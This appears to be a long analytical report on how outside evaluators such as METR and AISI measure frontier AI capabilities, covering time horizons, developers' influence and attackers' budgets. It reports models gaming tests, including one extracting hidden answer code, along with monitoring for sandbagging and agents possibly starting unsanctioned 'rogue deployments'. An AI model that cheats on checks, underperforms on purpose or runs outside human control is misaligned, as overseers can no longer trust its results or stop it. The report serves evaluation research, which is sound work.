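If the same proportion held for o1, about 35% of its failures would have been easy to fix. Suppose an agent fails 60 of 100 runs. About 21 of those failures would have an easy fix, and if all 21 runs then succeeded, the score would rise from 40% to 61%. The actual gain would probably be smaller, because an agent that gets past a tool error may fail later for a different reason.

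The evaluator's estimate also shows that METR was not using "spurious" quite as its guidelines do, since they define every spurious failure as easy to fix. An evaluator who followed the guidelines and counted all such runs as successes could therefore overstate what a small amount of work would achieve, while leaving them all as failures would understate it.

### GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR collected evidence on GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, beyond what a score alone can provide. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an AI monitor read the model's reasoning, caught many cases of cheating, and helped determine that GPT-5 was unlikely to be strategically underperforming. OpenAI also answered a new "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading.

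The main measurement was the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, at which a model succeeds half the time. GPT-5's horizon was 137 minutes. A comment in *tdko's shortform*, a forum thread, put it at 161 minutes with spurious failures excluded. METR later removed seven tasks that it considered faulty, which raised GPT-5's horizon by about 28%, to roughly 175 minutes.

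METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model released in November 2025, shows how hurried testing before release can be. METR received an early checkpoint on 4 November and another on 7 November. On 11 November it learned that the second was to be considered final. On 12 November it learned that a bug might have affected this checkpoint and that it should ideally rerun its tests. It collected its main results after that notice and sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November.

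The agents attempted 170 tasks, with up to 32 million tokens per attempt, the highest budget METR had used. Tokens beyond the first 5 million helped only modestly. METR also tried Codex, OpenAI's own agent software, which did much worse than METR's scaffold, with an estimated horizon of less than an hour. These results make it less likely that METR missed a large, easy gain on its own tasks, but they don't apply to every other task. For example, no model finished AISI's simulated network attack on fewer than 30 million tokens.

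The measured horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 to 350 minutes. Even apart from the wide interval, this is no ceiling on the length of task that the model can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon comes from fitting a logistic curve, which falls gradually as tasks get longer. With task length on a logarithmic scale, the curve can be written as

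P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time the task takes a skilled human, h is the 50% horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls. The 80% horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was about 30 minutes. Together, the two horizons imply a β of about 0.82, and the curve then gives the model roughly a 16% chance on a task that takes a human 20 hours.

METR ran two tasks that it thought would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours. The model failed all five attempts at each task, three of them with an early checkpoint. If its chance of success on each attempt was 16%, it would fail five times in a row about 41% of the time, so these failures are compatible with the curve.

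The average also combines tasks with very different success rates. On tasks that take a human 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts would help an attacker only on the tasks with mixed results, and the average doesn't show whether the attacker's task is one of them.

METR based its safety conclusion on an estimated upper bound for what OpenAI might develop over the next six months, not on a claim that the model could not do long tasks. It estimated the bound by extending the trend in the time horizons of OpenAI's models. It resampled its data to get a range of plausible growth rates, and moved the starting point back 60 days in case OpenAI had used a similarly capable model internally before the release. The 97.5th percentile of the projections for April 2026 was 13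 hours 25 minutes, and METR adopted 20 hours as a conservative bound. It judged that agents at this level would still be unlikely to speed up AI researchers tenfold, or to acquire resources and keep running despite people trying to stop them.

This argument holds even with some error in the measurement. When METR counted cheating as success and removed the seven faulty tasks, the horizon rose to about 5 hours 15 minutes, which METR still considered far from concerning. But the forecast multiplies any error in the starting measurement. If the true horizon had been one and a half times the measured one, the same rate of growth would have taken the 97.5th percentile to 20 hours. An error that large was quite possible. In January 2026 METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks and new software for running them, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose by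 11%, while those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%.

The argument also relied on what OpenAI told METR. Among other things, OpenAI stated that it had shared any elicitation techniques or internal tools known to improve performance drastically, and that the relevant capabilities had not been artificially suppressed. If the first statement is true, METR's test benefited from what a much larger staff had learned about the model, which helps more than a few extra days of METR's own work. METR assumed the statements were true without independently verifying them. The statements also could not cover techniques that nobody at OpenAI had thought of.

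METR looked for sandbagging in the visible reasoning from 81 runs. Its monitor flagged seven, all false alarms. The same monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging in an earlier dataset, so it would probably detect a model that openly planned to underperform. It would be less useful against a model that did not write its plan down. METR thought the model could fairly easily recognise one of METR's tests, and acknowledged that it had no great way to rule out deliberate underperformance.

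### Running out of hard tasks

To measure the length of tasks a model can do, an evaluator needs some tasks long enough for the model to fail. If the model succeeds at nearly everything, there are too few failures to determine where the fitted curve should fall. Better elicitation makes this problem worse by turning the remaining failures into successes.

In the spring of 2026, a model went beyond the range that METR could measure reliably. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its public chart on 8 May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, and that Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours. METR's warning came within six months of its forecast for OpenAI's models, but Mythos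 Preview comes from Anthropic, so it does not directly test that forecast.

Claude Mythos 5 followed in June. METR (2026) ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks, a small set chosen to give a quick upper bound. The model solved some tasks that had defeated every public model METR had tested, and METR could not place an upper bound on its capabilities. To get one from testing alone, METR would have had to develop more hard tasks. It still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based this partly on the general trend and a small amount of information from Anthropic. It had also seen the model misread nuanced instructions and, on an open-ended research task, choose poorly which results to focus on.

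Cheating made the measurements harder to interpret. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in the same month, the model exploited bugs in the test environment more often than any public model METR had run in its standard agent setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored such runs:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
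|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR usually counts runs in which a model cheated as failures, but the model may have been able to do those tasks honestly. If METR leaves the runs out, it has no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. METR considered none of the resulting figures a robust measurement. It concluded from the long-term trend and benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI that the model was not far beyond the state of the art and would not enable fully automated AI research.

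More tasks would help, but they are slow to make and run. Someone has to estimate how long each task takes a skilled human, usually by paying people to do it. METR runs each task six times, for about a thousand runs in all. In theory these take a day, but with broken infrastructure, faulty tasks and checks for cheating, an evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's newer evidence on public models. In the rest of the title, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues write that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

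### Relying on the developer's evidence

By the autumn of 2026, METR's pre-release assessments depended heavily on what the developer told it. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on scores Anthropic provided on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with an Anthropic employee, and what it knew about earlier models. It supplemented these with its own tests over 10 business days, including Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model quickly.

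METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later, again with 10 business days, and used five tasks. METR (2026) next evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 and concluded that it was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR was uncertain whether Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research but thought this unlikely. It reached these views by 23 September, using an early snapshot of the model, and published them on 9 November.

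| Model | What METR had | METR's own tests | Strength of the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | About two weeks, visible reasoning, checklist answers | 170 tasks | Low risk for six months if trends hold |
| Claude Mythos 5 | API access, a little developer information | 38 hard software tasks and a research task | No upper bound from testing; full automation of multi-week research unlikely |
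| GPT-5.6 Sol | API access, a version without guardrails, raw reasoning, questionnaire answers | Time-horizon tasks | No robust measurement; fully automated AI research not expected |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10 business days of API access | Five tasks | Preliminary; not a check on any policy threshold |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | API access, developer information | Included Budget NanoGPT Speedrun | Uncertain; full automation of AI research unlikely |

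Neither METR's list of its access to GPT-5.6 Sol nor its log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max includes fine-tuning, though its 2024 guidelines asked for at least basic fine-tuning. Its absence matters less than it would have in 2024, because developers now train their models extensively to follow instructions and use tools. But without fine-tuning, METR could not check whether a skill that seemed missing would appear after a little training.

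Developers tend to present the results more simply. In its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, Anthropic judged that the model was far from substituting for the company's researchers, and that AI was not producing a sustained doubling in the pace of development. It added that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination". METR had stated that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. Findings consistent with the determination provide almost no support for it if the five tasks would have given much the same result had it been false.

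METR drafted the summary for the Opus 5.5 card, and Anthropic could then review and edit it before METR signed off on the final text. OpenAI had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol. METR understood that OpenAI was checking only for confidential material, and said that it had not changed any conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

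### Evaluators inside the company

Evaluators who work inside a company can learn things that API tests can't reveal, such as what its own staff have managed to do with the model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, was an early attempt at such an assessment. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning, and information about how they used and monitored AI. METR asked whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they could plausibly start small ones but could not make them highly robust against security measures. METR expected this limit to weaken substantially over the following months.

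A longer assessment at Anthropic followed. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for eleven weeks, from August to October, or about half a year of work for one person. They held around 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use.

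They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The estimate used an index that combines many benchmarks. When they included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

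This kind of evidence partly makes up for limited elicitation effort, because Anthropic's researchers use its models all day and have every reason to get as much work out of them as possible. If a model could do nearly all of their work, they would probably notice, and the company's progress would speed up sharply. The absence of such a speedup is better evidence about whether a model can automate research than its failure on five tasks in ten days. It is much weaker evidence about abilities that the staff have no reason to use, such as designing a pathogen.

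Deeper access also made it easier for METR to disagree with Anthropic. METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's August risk report, using a private version of the report and extensive non-public data, and found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. An evaluator with only an API would have had trouble making that case, since Anthropic's own arguments depend on internal evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers the company's February report, notes that Anthropic relied substantially on internal research tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of how its staff use the models.

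The public learned much less than METR did. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could freely share its main conclusions and describe what was missing. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers cannot judge whether METR chose the right one.

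Working inside a company also makes evaluators more dependent on it. In its spring pilot, METR let any company withdraw silently before approving the use of its non-public information. METR acknowledged its need for good working relationships affected some of its judgements, including how hard it pushed back on redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its core assessment. METR stood by its conclusions, and it considered the pilot much better than earlier arrangements because the companies had no right to approve the final report. A commenter on the report's summary thought the evaluator needed the relationship more than the company needed the evaluation.

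## How evaluators' budgets compare with those of other actors

If an evaluator fails to elicit a capability from a model, that is fairly good evidence that a lone amateur would fail too, but much weaker evidence that an intelligence agency would. Estimating the size of this difference, even roughly, requires some idea of what each kind of actor could spend.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, published by the American research organization RAND (2024), provides a useful scale for comparing budgets. It divides attackers' operations into five categories of operational capacity (OC), from OC1 to OC5. An OC1 operation is about what one person with limited security expertise could do in several days on up to $1,000. An OC5 operation has about 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on up to $1 billion. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) use the same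 categories in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* to study how AI companies can protect their research secrets.

RAND designed the scale for the theft of model weights, not for elicitation. A team that can break into a data centre may include nobody who can fine-tune a model. OC3 groups criminal syndicates with disgruntled employees because defending against them costs about the same, but an employee of an AI company probably knows far more about elicitation. The budgets are also hard to interpret. An OC4 operation has 100 people for a year and up to $10 million, all of which would go on wages if each person earned $100,000. RAND calls its single scale a simplification. For elicitation, the figures are useful only as orders of magnitude.

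In the table, the money, staff and time for lone users, criminal groups and states come from RAND's categories. Most of the other entries are rough judgements.

| Actor | Money for one effort | Staff and time | Fine-tuning | Private data | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone user (OC1–OC2) | $1,000 to $10,000 | One person, days to weeks | Open-weight models on rented hardware | Little | Few each, but many such users |
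| Criminal group (OC3) | Up to $1 million | Ten professionals, months | Open-weight or stolen models | Stolen files and passwords | Many, on many victims |
| Company | Depends on expected profit | Specialists, for years | Open-weight models, or closed ones with the developer's consent | Often extensive in its own field | Continuous use |
| State (OC4–OC5) | $10 million to $1 billion | 100 to 1,000 people, a year or more | Open-weight or stolen models | Secret research, undisclosed software flaws | Many long projects |
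| Open-weight community | No single budget | Anyone interested, for as long as the model is useful | Unrestricted | Whatever members share | Very many, and varied |
| Third-party evaluator | Often tokens from the developer | A small team, days to weeks | Rare for closed models | Its own test tasks | Five or six per task |

Most companies and most people who experiment with open-weight models mean no harm. They matter here because malicious actors can use what they produce. A security firm might spend a year making a model better at finding software flaws, then unknowingly sell the product to a criminal. If someone publishes a better scaffold for an open-weight model, attackers can use it without having to develop it themselves.

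Each of RAND's budgets also covers only one operation. According to the definitions that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce, the most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. The annual budget of AISI's American counterpart, $10 million, would pay for one OC4 operation. AISI's £66 million a year has to cover many models and several kinds of risk. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommended in August 2026 that the US body receive at least $84 million a year, and had earlier proposed a staff of 184.

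### What a hacking test costs

Inference is the easiest resource to price. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, use results from 71 of AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent has to exploit a flaw in a computer system to find a hidden string of characters. AISI ran each model five times on each task, with a cap of 50 million tokens per run. For one model, that makes

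71 × 5 = 355 runs

and at most

355 × 50 million = 17.75 billion tokens.

The actual total is lower, because a run can end as soon as the agent finds the string.

AISI reported an average cost of about $10 per run at this cap, so one model's 355 runs would cost about $3,550. At that price, a professional hacker with RAND's OC2 budget of $10,000 could afford to run the test almost three times. At $60 per run, which is more than any run cost, the total would be $21,300. These prices are for models released up to November 2025, and newer ones may cost more.

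The evaluator spreads 355 runs over 71 tasks to find out what the model can do in general, but an attacker has no reason to do the same and can use every run on one target. The next table shows how much that concentration helps. The fourth column gives the lowest success rate per run at which the attacker would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, and the last column gives the chance that an evaluator with five runs would see any success at that rate.

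| Attacker's budget | Runs at $10 | Runs at $60 | Success rate the attacker needs (at $10 a run) | Evaluator's chance of seeing a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 100 | 16 | 3% | 14% |
| $10,000 | 1,000 | 166 | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| $1 million | 100,000 | 16,666 | 0.003% | 0.015% |

So even a hobbyist can outspend a well-funded evaluator on any single task. The comparison favors attackers, because it assumes that they pay no wages, that their runs are independent, and that a failed run does them no harm. It also assumes that the model sometimes succeeds. If the scaffold hides a line of a log file that the model needs, the model will fail whether it is run five times or 100,000 times.

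Longer runs also help, but with diminishing returns. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* argues that performance levels off past a certain number of tokens. On AISI's hacking tasks, each doubling of the token budget added about the same amount to the success rate, and an actor with a hundred times the budget per run gets fewer than seven doublings.

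Many evaluators allow much less per run than AISI did. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares models on nine benchmarks, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, or less than $2 each. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) capped runs on Cybench, another set of hacking tasks, at $0.80 and counted any run that cost more as a failure. An attacker with $1,000 could spend 1,250 times as much on one problem. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs*, METR staff member joelbkr gives the example of WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems that would each take a person a few hours and cost hundreds of dollars in labour. Agents spend at most a few dollars per run on them.

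Actors who are skilled at setting up agents can do more with a small budget. A test of different agent setups, described by Hugging Face, found a 33-fold spread in cost on identical tasks. An attacker who can't get access to the best model may also be able to do some of the same work by running a cheap one for longer. In *Beyond Success Rate*, most models gained little after about 50 tool calls on Cybench, but the inexpensive DeepSeek v4 Flash was still solving new tasks after more than 800.

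### Time, staff and private data

Evaluators often run out of time before money. METR, for example, uses a significant amount of free tokens from AI companies. But Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers now get days with a model instead of weeks, and that they often share one API connection with other testers and quickly reach its usage limits. To use all 17.75 billion tokens in ten days, an evaluator would have to process about 1.2 million tokens a minute nonstop, while an attacker with the same usage limit could take longer.

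The difference in staff is larger. Five people working full-time through a ten-business-day evaluation would put in ten person-weeks. That is probably more than the lone professional in OC2, who has several weeks, but far less than the ten professionals in OC3, who have several months each. METR's eleven-week stay at Anthropic came to about half a person-year, compared with 100 person-years for an OC4 operation. An evaluator's staff may be better at elicitation than any of these attackers, which would make up for some of the difference. But much of the work is reading failed runs and building tools, and a large team can do more of it.

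Private data can cost far more than computation. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. Canal said that to build it responsibly, the company would have to buy information about such flaws, known as zero-days, for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, the zero-days for a suite of 71 such tasks would cost between $3.55 million and $7.1 million. The lower figure is a thousand times the average inference bill for AISI's suite.

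RAND points out that states develop attack tools once and use them many times, so a new operation costs them much less than it would if they had to build its tools from scratch. The US Department of Defense allocated at least $3.7 billion to cyber operations in 2020, and estimates of North Korea's annual spending range from about $400 million to $800 million. A state could also train a model on its collection of undisclosed software flaws. No outside evaluator has anything comparable, though a government body such as AISI may be able to learn more from its own country's security services than METR can.

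Fine-tuning requires hardware as well as data. AISI has better access to hardware than most evaluators, with priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing resources. But hardware doesn't help with a closed model unless the developer also allows fine-tuning, which is rare. A state that had stolen the weights could spend months fine-tuning the model for one dangerous skill, trying different data and training methods, whereas an evaluator with ten days would probably finish one attempt at most.

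A state may also have better elicitation methods than an evaluator. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that many valuable research ideas are short enough to leak in a conversation or through a glimpse of a screen. If spies learned how a developer gets the best performance from its models, their government would have that knowledge without years of research, but it would still need the hardware, data and engineers to use it.

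### Where evaluators have the advantage

Evaluators can have advantages that attackers cannot easily get. With a helpful-only model, they don't have to get around refusals or worry that the developer will close their account. They can ask the developer's engineers which settings work best. They also know the answers to their own tests, so they can tell at once when a run has succeeded and see how close a failed run came.

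Extra attempts can help a model much more when it is told whether each answer is right. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions. The extra submissions raised the success rate by about 25 percentage points when the software gave the models this feedback, and by about 9 points when it didn't. On three other benchmarks, feedback made no significant difference.

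The evaluator's feedback advantage over a real attacker depends on the task. A hacker can usually tell when a break-in has worked, and so gets nearly the same feedback as an evaluator. Someone trying to grow a pathogen may need weeks of laboratory work to find out whether one step of the model's advice was correct. Evaluators who can grade that advice immediately have a real advantage, so a model's failure on such a test supports a somewhat stronger bound on what it can do.

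Evaluators can't reproduce the variety of approaches that users try. Suppose that one user in a million would think of a method that works. In a team of 100 evaluators with the same mix of ideas, the chance that anyone would think of it is about 0.01%. Among ten million users, the chance that nobody would is

(1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000,000 ≈ e⁻¹⁰,

or about 0.005%. Expert evaluators are much more likely than average users to find a good method, so the real difference is smaller. The person who finds the method probably isn't malicious, but attackers can use it once it is public.

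### Amateurs and states

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluators testing for misuse have to be better than attackers at finding the dangerous things a model can do. They think evaluators can probably outdo amateurs, who lack resources and expertise, but might not match states. It is hard to know how far evaluators fall short of states, because states' abilities are classified.

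They suggest that the gap between evaluators' and states' budgets may matter less if a model doesn't significantly exceed human abilities, because a state may then find it easier to pursue its goals directly than to spend heavily on eliciting the model's capabilities. An agency that employs 1,000 skilled hackers, for example, gains little from a model that hacks like a competent graduate. On this view, evaluators can match the elicitation effort of the amateurs who would benefit most from the model, and fall short only of the actors who need it least.

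This reply is reasonable for a weak model, but it depends on the state already having experts. A government with hundreds of millions of dollars but few virologists could afford a great deal of elicitation and would gain much from a model that knew virology. The reply works best for the few states with strong programmes of their own in the relevant field.

Barnett and Thiergart themselves expect states to invest heavily if a model exceeds human abilities or makes an attack possible on a new scale by automating work that people could do. By 2026 both conditions were at least partly met. According to IFP, available models significantly outperform human virologists on questions about troubleshooting complex laboratory protocols, and models have designed working viral genomes. A version of Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks from start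 to finish. In July 2026 OpenAI's models breached the AI company Hugging Face on their own during safety testing.

Low cost is another reason for states to use models. Models needed at least 30 million tokens for "The Last Ones", a simulated attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In AISI's cheaper tests, a run that used all 50 million tokens cost less than $60, so 30 million tokens would cost less than $36 at the same rate. A stronger model may cost several times as much per token, and some attempts will fail, but using a model would still cost far less than 20 hours of an expert's time. A state could also run thousands of copies at once, and even states with excellent hackers don't have thousands of them to spare.

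The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* describes METR's proposed "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and human workers achieve the same improvement for the same cost. The agent is cheaper below that budget, and people are cheaper above it. Early results on a competition to speed up the training of a small language model were underwhelming. If the horizon were measured for hacking or weapons research, a low one would support the claim that states with large budgets would rather pay people, while a high one would suggest that states had good reason to put serious effort into elicitation.

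Models that exceed experts are harder to evaluate because, as Barnett and Thiergart point out, nobody can collect training examples of a kind of software flaw that no human has discovered. But in hacking, a program can often check whether an attack worked, so a model can learn by trial and error without human examples. That takes a lot of computation, which states have the money for. An outside evaluator's failure to elicit a dangerous capability is therefore weak evidence that a state could not misuse a model that exceeds experts, unless someone with much greater resources has also tried and failed.

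### The developer's own effort

The developer is the most obvious candidate to outspend an outside evaluator. A large AI company has the weights, the hardware, the training data and the people who built the model. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Post-training is also a form of elicitation, since its purpose is to turn what a model has learned into useful performance. In PostTrainBench, AI agents have ten hours and a single processor to post-train a model. According to joelbkr, the agents' token spending is orders of magnitude below what developers spent on their official versions of the same models.

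An evaluator who tests a finished model therefore benefits from the developer's work to improve it, most of all when testing for dangerous skills that are close to profitable ones. Developers try hard to make models good at programming, and a model that programs well will often be good at finding flaws in programs too. If it still fails at hacking, it does so despite expensive training in closely related skills. Few customers want help growing a dangerous pathogen, so commercial training gives much less reason to think that a model's test results on that task show the best it can do.

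The developer can also test for dangerous capabilities directly, with more staff and computation than any outside evaluator has. If it failed to elicit a capability, that would be better evidence about what a criminal group could do than an outside evaluator's failure. But the developer has a commercial interest in finding little dangerous capability, and outsiders can't usually see how hard it tried. An outside evaluator can help by checking how the developer ran its tests, which takes less computation than repeating them.

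### Falling prices

As the cost per token falls, more people can afford a given amount of elicitation. AISI makes this point about large token budgets. In 2024 RAND estimated that inference cost less than $5 per million tokens. At that price, a 50-million-token run would have cost up to $250, compared with less than $60 in AISI's later tests. The comparison is rough, partly because agents reread the same text many times and providers often charge less for that.

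The effect on RAND's categories is easy to work out. Suppose that the cost of a given effort halves every eight months. After t months, an effort that costs C₀ today will cost

C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/8).

If the cost of a given elicitation effort halves every eight months, it falls to a tenth in about 27 months. Someone with an OC1 budget of $1,000 could then do what takes an OC2 budget of $10,000 today. An OC3 effort would fall from $1 million to $10,000 in about 53 months. The eight-month figure comes from training, not inference. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the computation needed to train a language model to a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Inference prices may fall faster or slower, but the calculation illustrates how quickly a bound can stop applying to the people it was meant for.

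Long tasks are already less expensive than their token counts suggest. AISI estimates that a task that would take a person a week needs billions of tokens. At $1.20 per million tokens, each billion costs $1,200, slightly more than the $1,000 budget of an OC1 actor. At a tenth of that price, $1,000 would buy more than eight billion tokens.

Lower prices also let evaluators run larger tests, but a test they have already run still covers only the tokens it used. If an evaluator reported in 2026 that $10,000 of inference was not enough to complete an attack, an attacker with $10,000 in 2028 might be able to buy ten times as many tokens from the same model. Evaluators should therefore state their budgets in tokens as well as dollars. The developer of a closed model can raise the price, limit long runs or withdraw the model, whereas the price of running an open-weight model depends on whoever offers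 the cheapest hardware.

Some of an attacker's costs, such as skilled labor, laboratory equipment and zero-day exploits, don't fall with the price of computation. Cheaper tokens make less difference to attacks that depend on these, so a test that the model fails may remain informative for longer.

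## Experiments that raise the inference budget

An evaluator can measure part of the elicitation gap directly by keeping a model's tasks, tools and instructions fixed and changing only how many tokens it may use. Raising the budget takes little skill and no special access, so anyone who can pay for the tokens could probably get the same improvement. In June 2026 McFadyen and colleagues at AISI published a broad experiment of this kind.

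### How AISI's experiment worked

The experiment used 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026. McFadyen and colleagues ran six of them, three generations each from Anthropic and OpenAI, on five benchmarks. They also reused AISI's existing results from two hacking tests, one covering ten models and the other five.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Tasks | Token cap per run |
|---|---|---|---|
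| TerminalBench 2.0 | Complete technical jobs at a command line | 86 | 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Change real software so that it passes tests | 100 | 30 million |
| FrontierMath | Solve expert-level mathematics problems | 12 | 10 million |
| HealthBench Hard | Answer medical questions, graded against doctors' criteria | 100 | 10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer expert-level academic questions | 100 | 5 million |
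| AISI's capture-the-flag tasks | Find a hidden string in a computer system | 71 | 50 million |
| The Last Ones | Carry out a simulated network attack in 32 steps | 1 | 100 million |

On the first five benchmarks, each model attempted every task ten times, five times with feedback on its answers and five times without. That makes

398 × 6 × 10 = 23,880 runs.

On the hacking tests, each model had five runs per task, always with feedback.

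The agent was simple, but two features let it use a large budget. When a run's text exceeded 130,000 tokens, the software replaced the earlier part with a summary written by the model. The model could also submit up to 999 answers per run, and after each one the software prompted it to refine the answer or try a substantially different approach. In runs with feedback, the software also reported whether the answer was right or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned. In runs without feedback, it reported only that the answer had been saved.

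A run ended when the tokens ran out or, with feedback, when the model gave a fully correct answer. It also ended if a second model judged that the agent had submitted essentially the same answer at least three times in a row.

### Success curves and the slope at the cap

Evaluators don't need a separate experiment for every budget. They can run each task once with a high cap and record when the model first reached its best answer. For run i, let sᵢ be the score of that answer, which on most of these benchmarks is 1 for a solved task and 0 otherwise, and let κᵢ be the number of tokens the model had used by then. The run contributes

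Sᵢ(t) = sᵢ if κᵢ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise.

The cumulative success curve is the average over all N runs:

y(t) = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ(t).

On a pass-or-fail benchmark, y(t) is the share of runs that produced a right answer within their first t tokens. The curve cannot fall, because a right answer still counts even if the model later replaces it with a wrong one.

The slope at the cap measures how fast the curve was still rising when the test stopped:

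slope = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log₁₀(2).

Dividing the gain from one doubling of the token budget by log₁₀(2), about 0.301, converts it to the gain from a tenfold increase. If 47% of runs have succeeded at half the cap and 50% at the cap, the slope is 3/0.301, or about 10 percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. If the curve continued at that rate, a budget ten times the cap would raise the score to about 60%.

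If scores are still rising with the inference budget at the largest budget tested, the final score is a lower bound even for someone who uses the same agent, because the evaluator stopped some runs while they were still progressing toward an answer.

McFadyen and colleagues call remaining growth weak when the slope is below 1 point per tenfold increase in inference budget. By that standard, all six models were still improving at the cap on TerminalBench, as were all ten on the capture-the-flag tasks and three of five on The Last Ones. On HealthBench, all six had levelled off within 16,000 tokens. Results were mixed on FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and Humanity's Last Exam.

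These labels can depend on very few runs. A slope of 1 corresponds to a gain of 0.3 points between half the cap and the cap. Each model has 355 runs on the capture-the-flag tasks, so it needs two successes in that range for its slope to exceed 1. On FrontierMath, each model has 60 runs under each feedback condition, so a single success in that range gives a slope of about 5.5 points.

### Gains beyond the usual budgets

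McFadyen and colleagues compared scores at their budget caps with scores at the budgets that published evaluations typically use. When the typical budget was a range, the researchers measured the gain from its upper end. The last column below shows each gain divided by the logarithm of the budget increase, so that gains can be compared across benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Usual budget | Cap | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
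|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | about 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | about 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro both show small gains, but for different reasons. The cap on TerminalBench was only 1.4 times the largest usual budget, so the gain would have been small even if scores rose steeply with budget. On SWE-Bench Pro, nearly doubling the tokens had almost no effect on scores, and the same was true of multiplying them by 625 on HealthBench.

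Results on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam differed greatly between models, which the averages don't show. FrontierMath had only 12 problems, so the 11.7-point gain means that models solved an average of 1.4 more problems. Newer models may have seen some of these problems in training, because they come from the public part of the benchmark.

In a blog post on the same work, AISI reported that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%. This is compatible with the small gains in the paper, where the starting budgets were 7.3 million and 16 million tokens and most of the improvement had already occurred.

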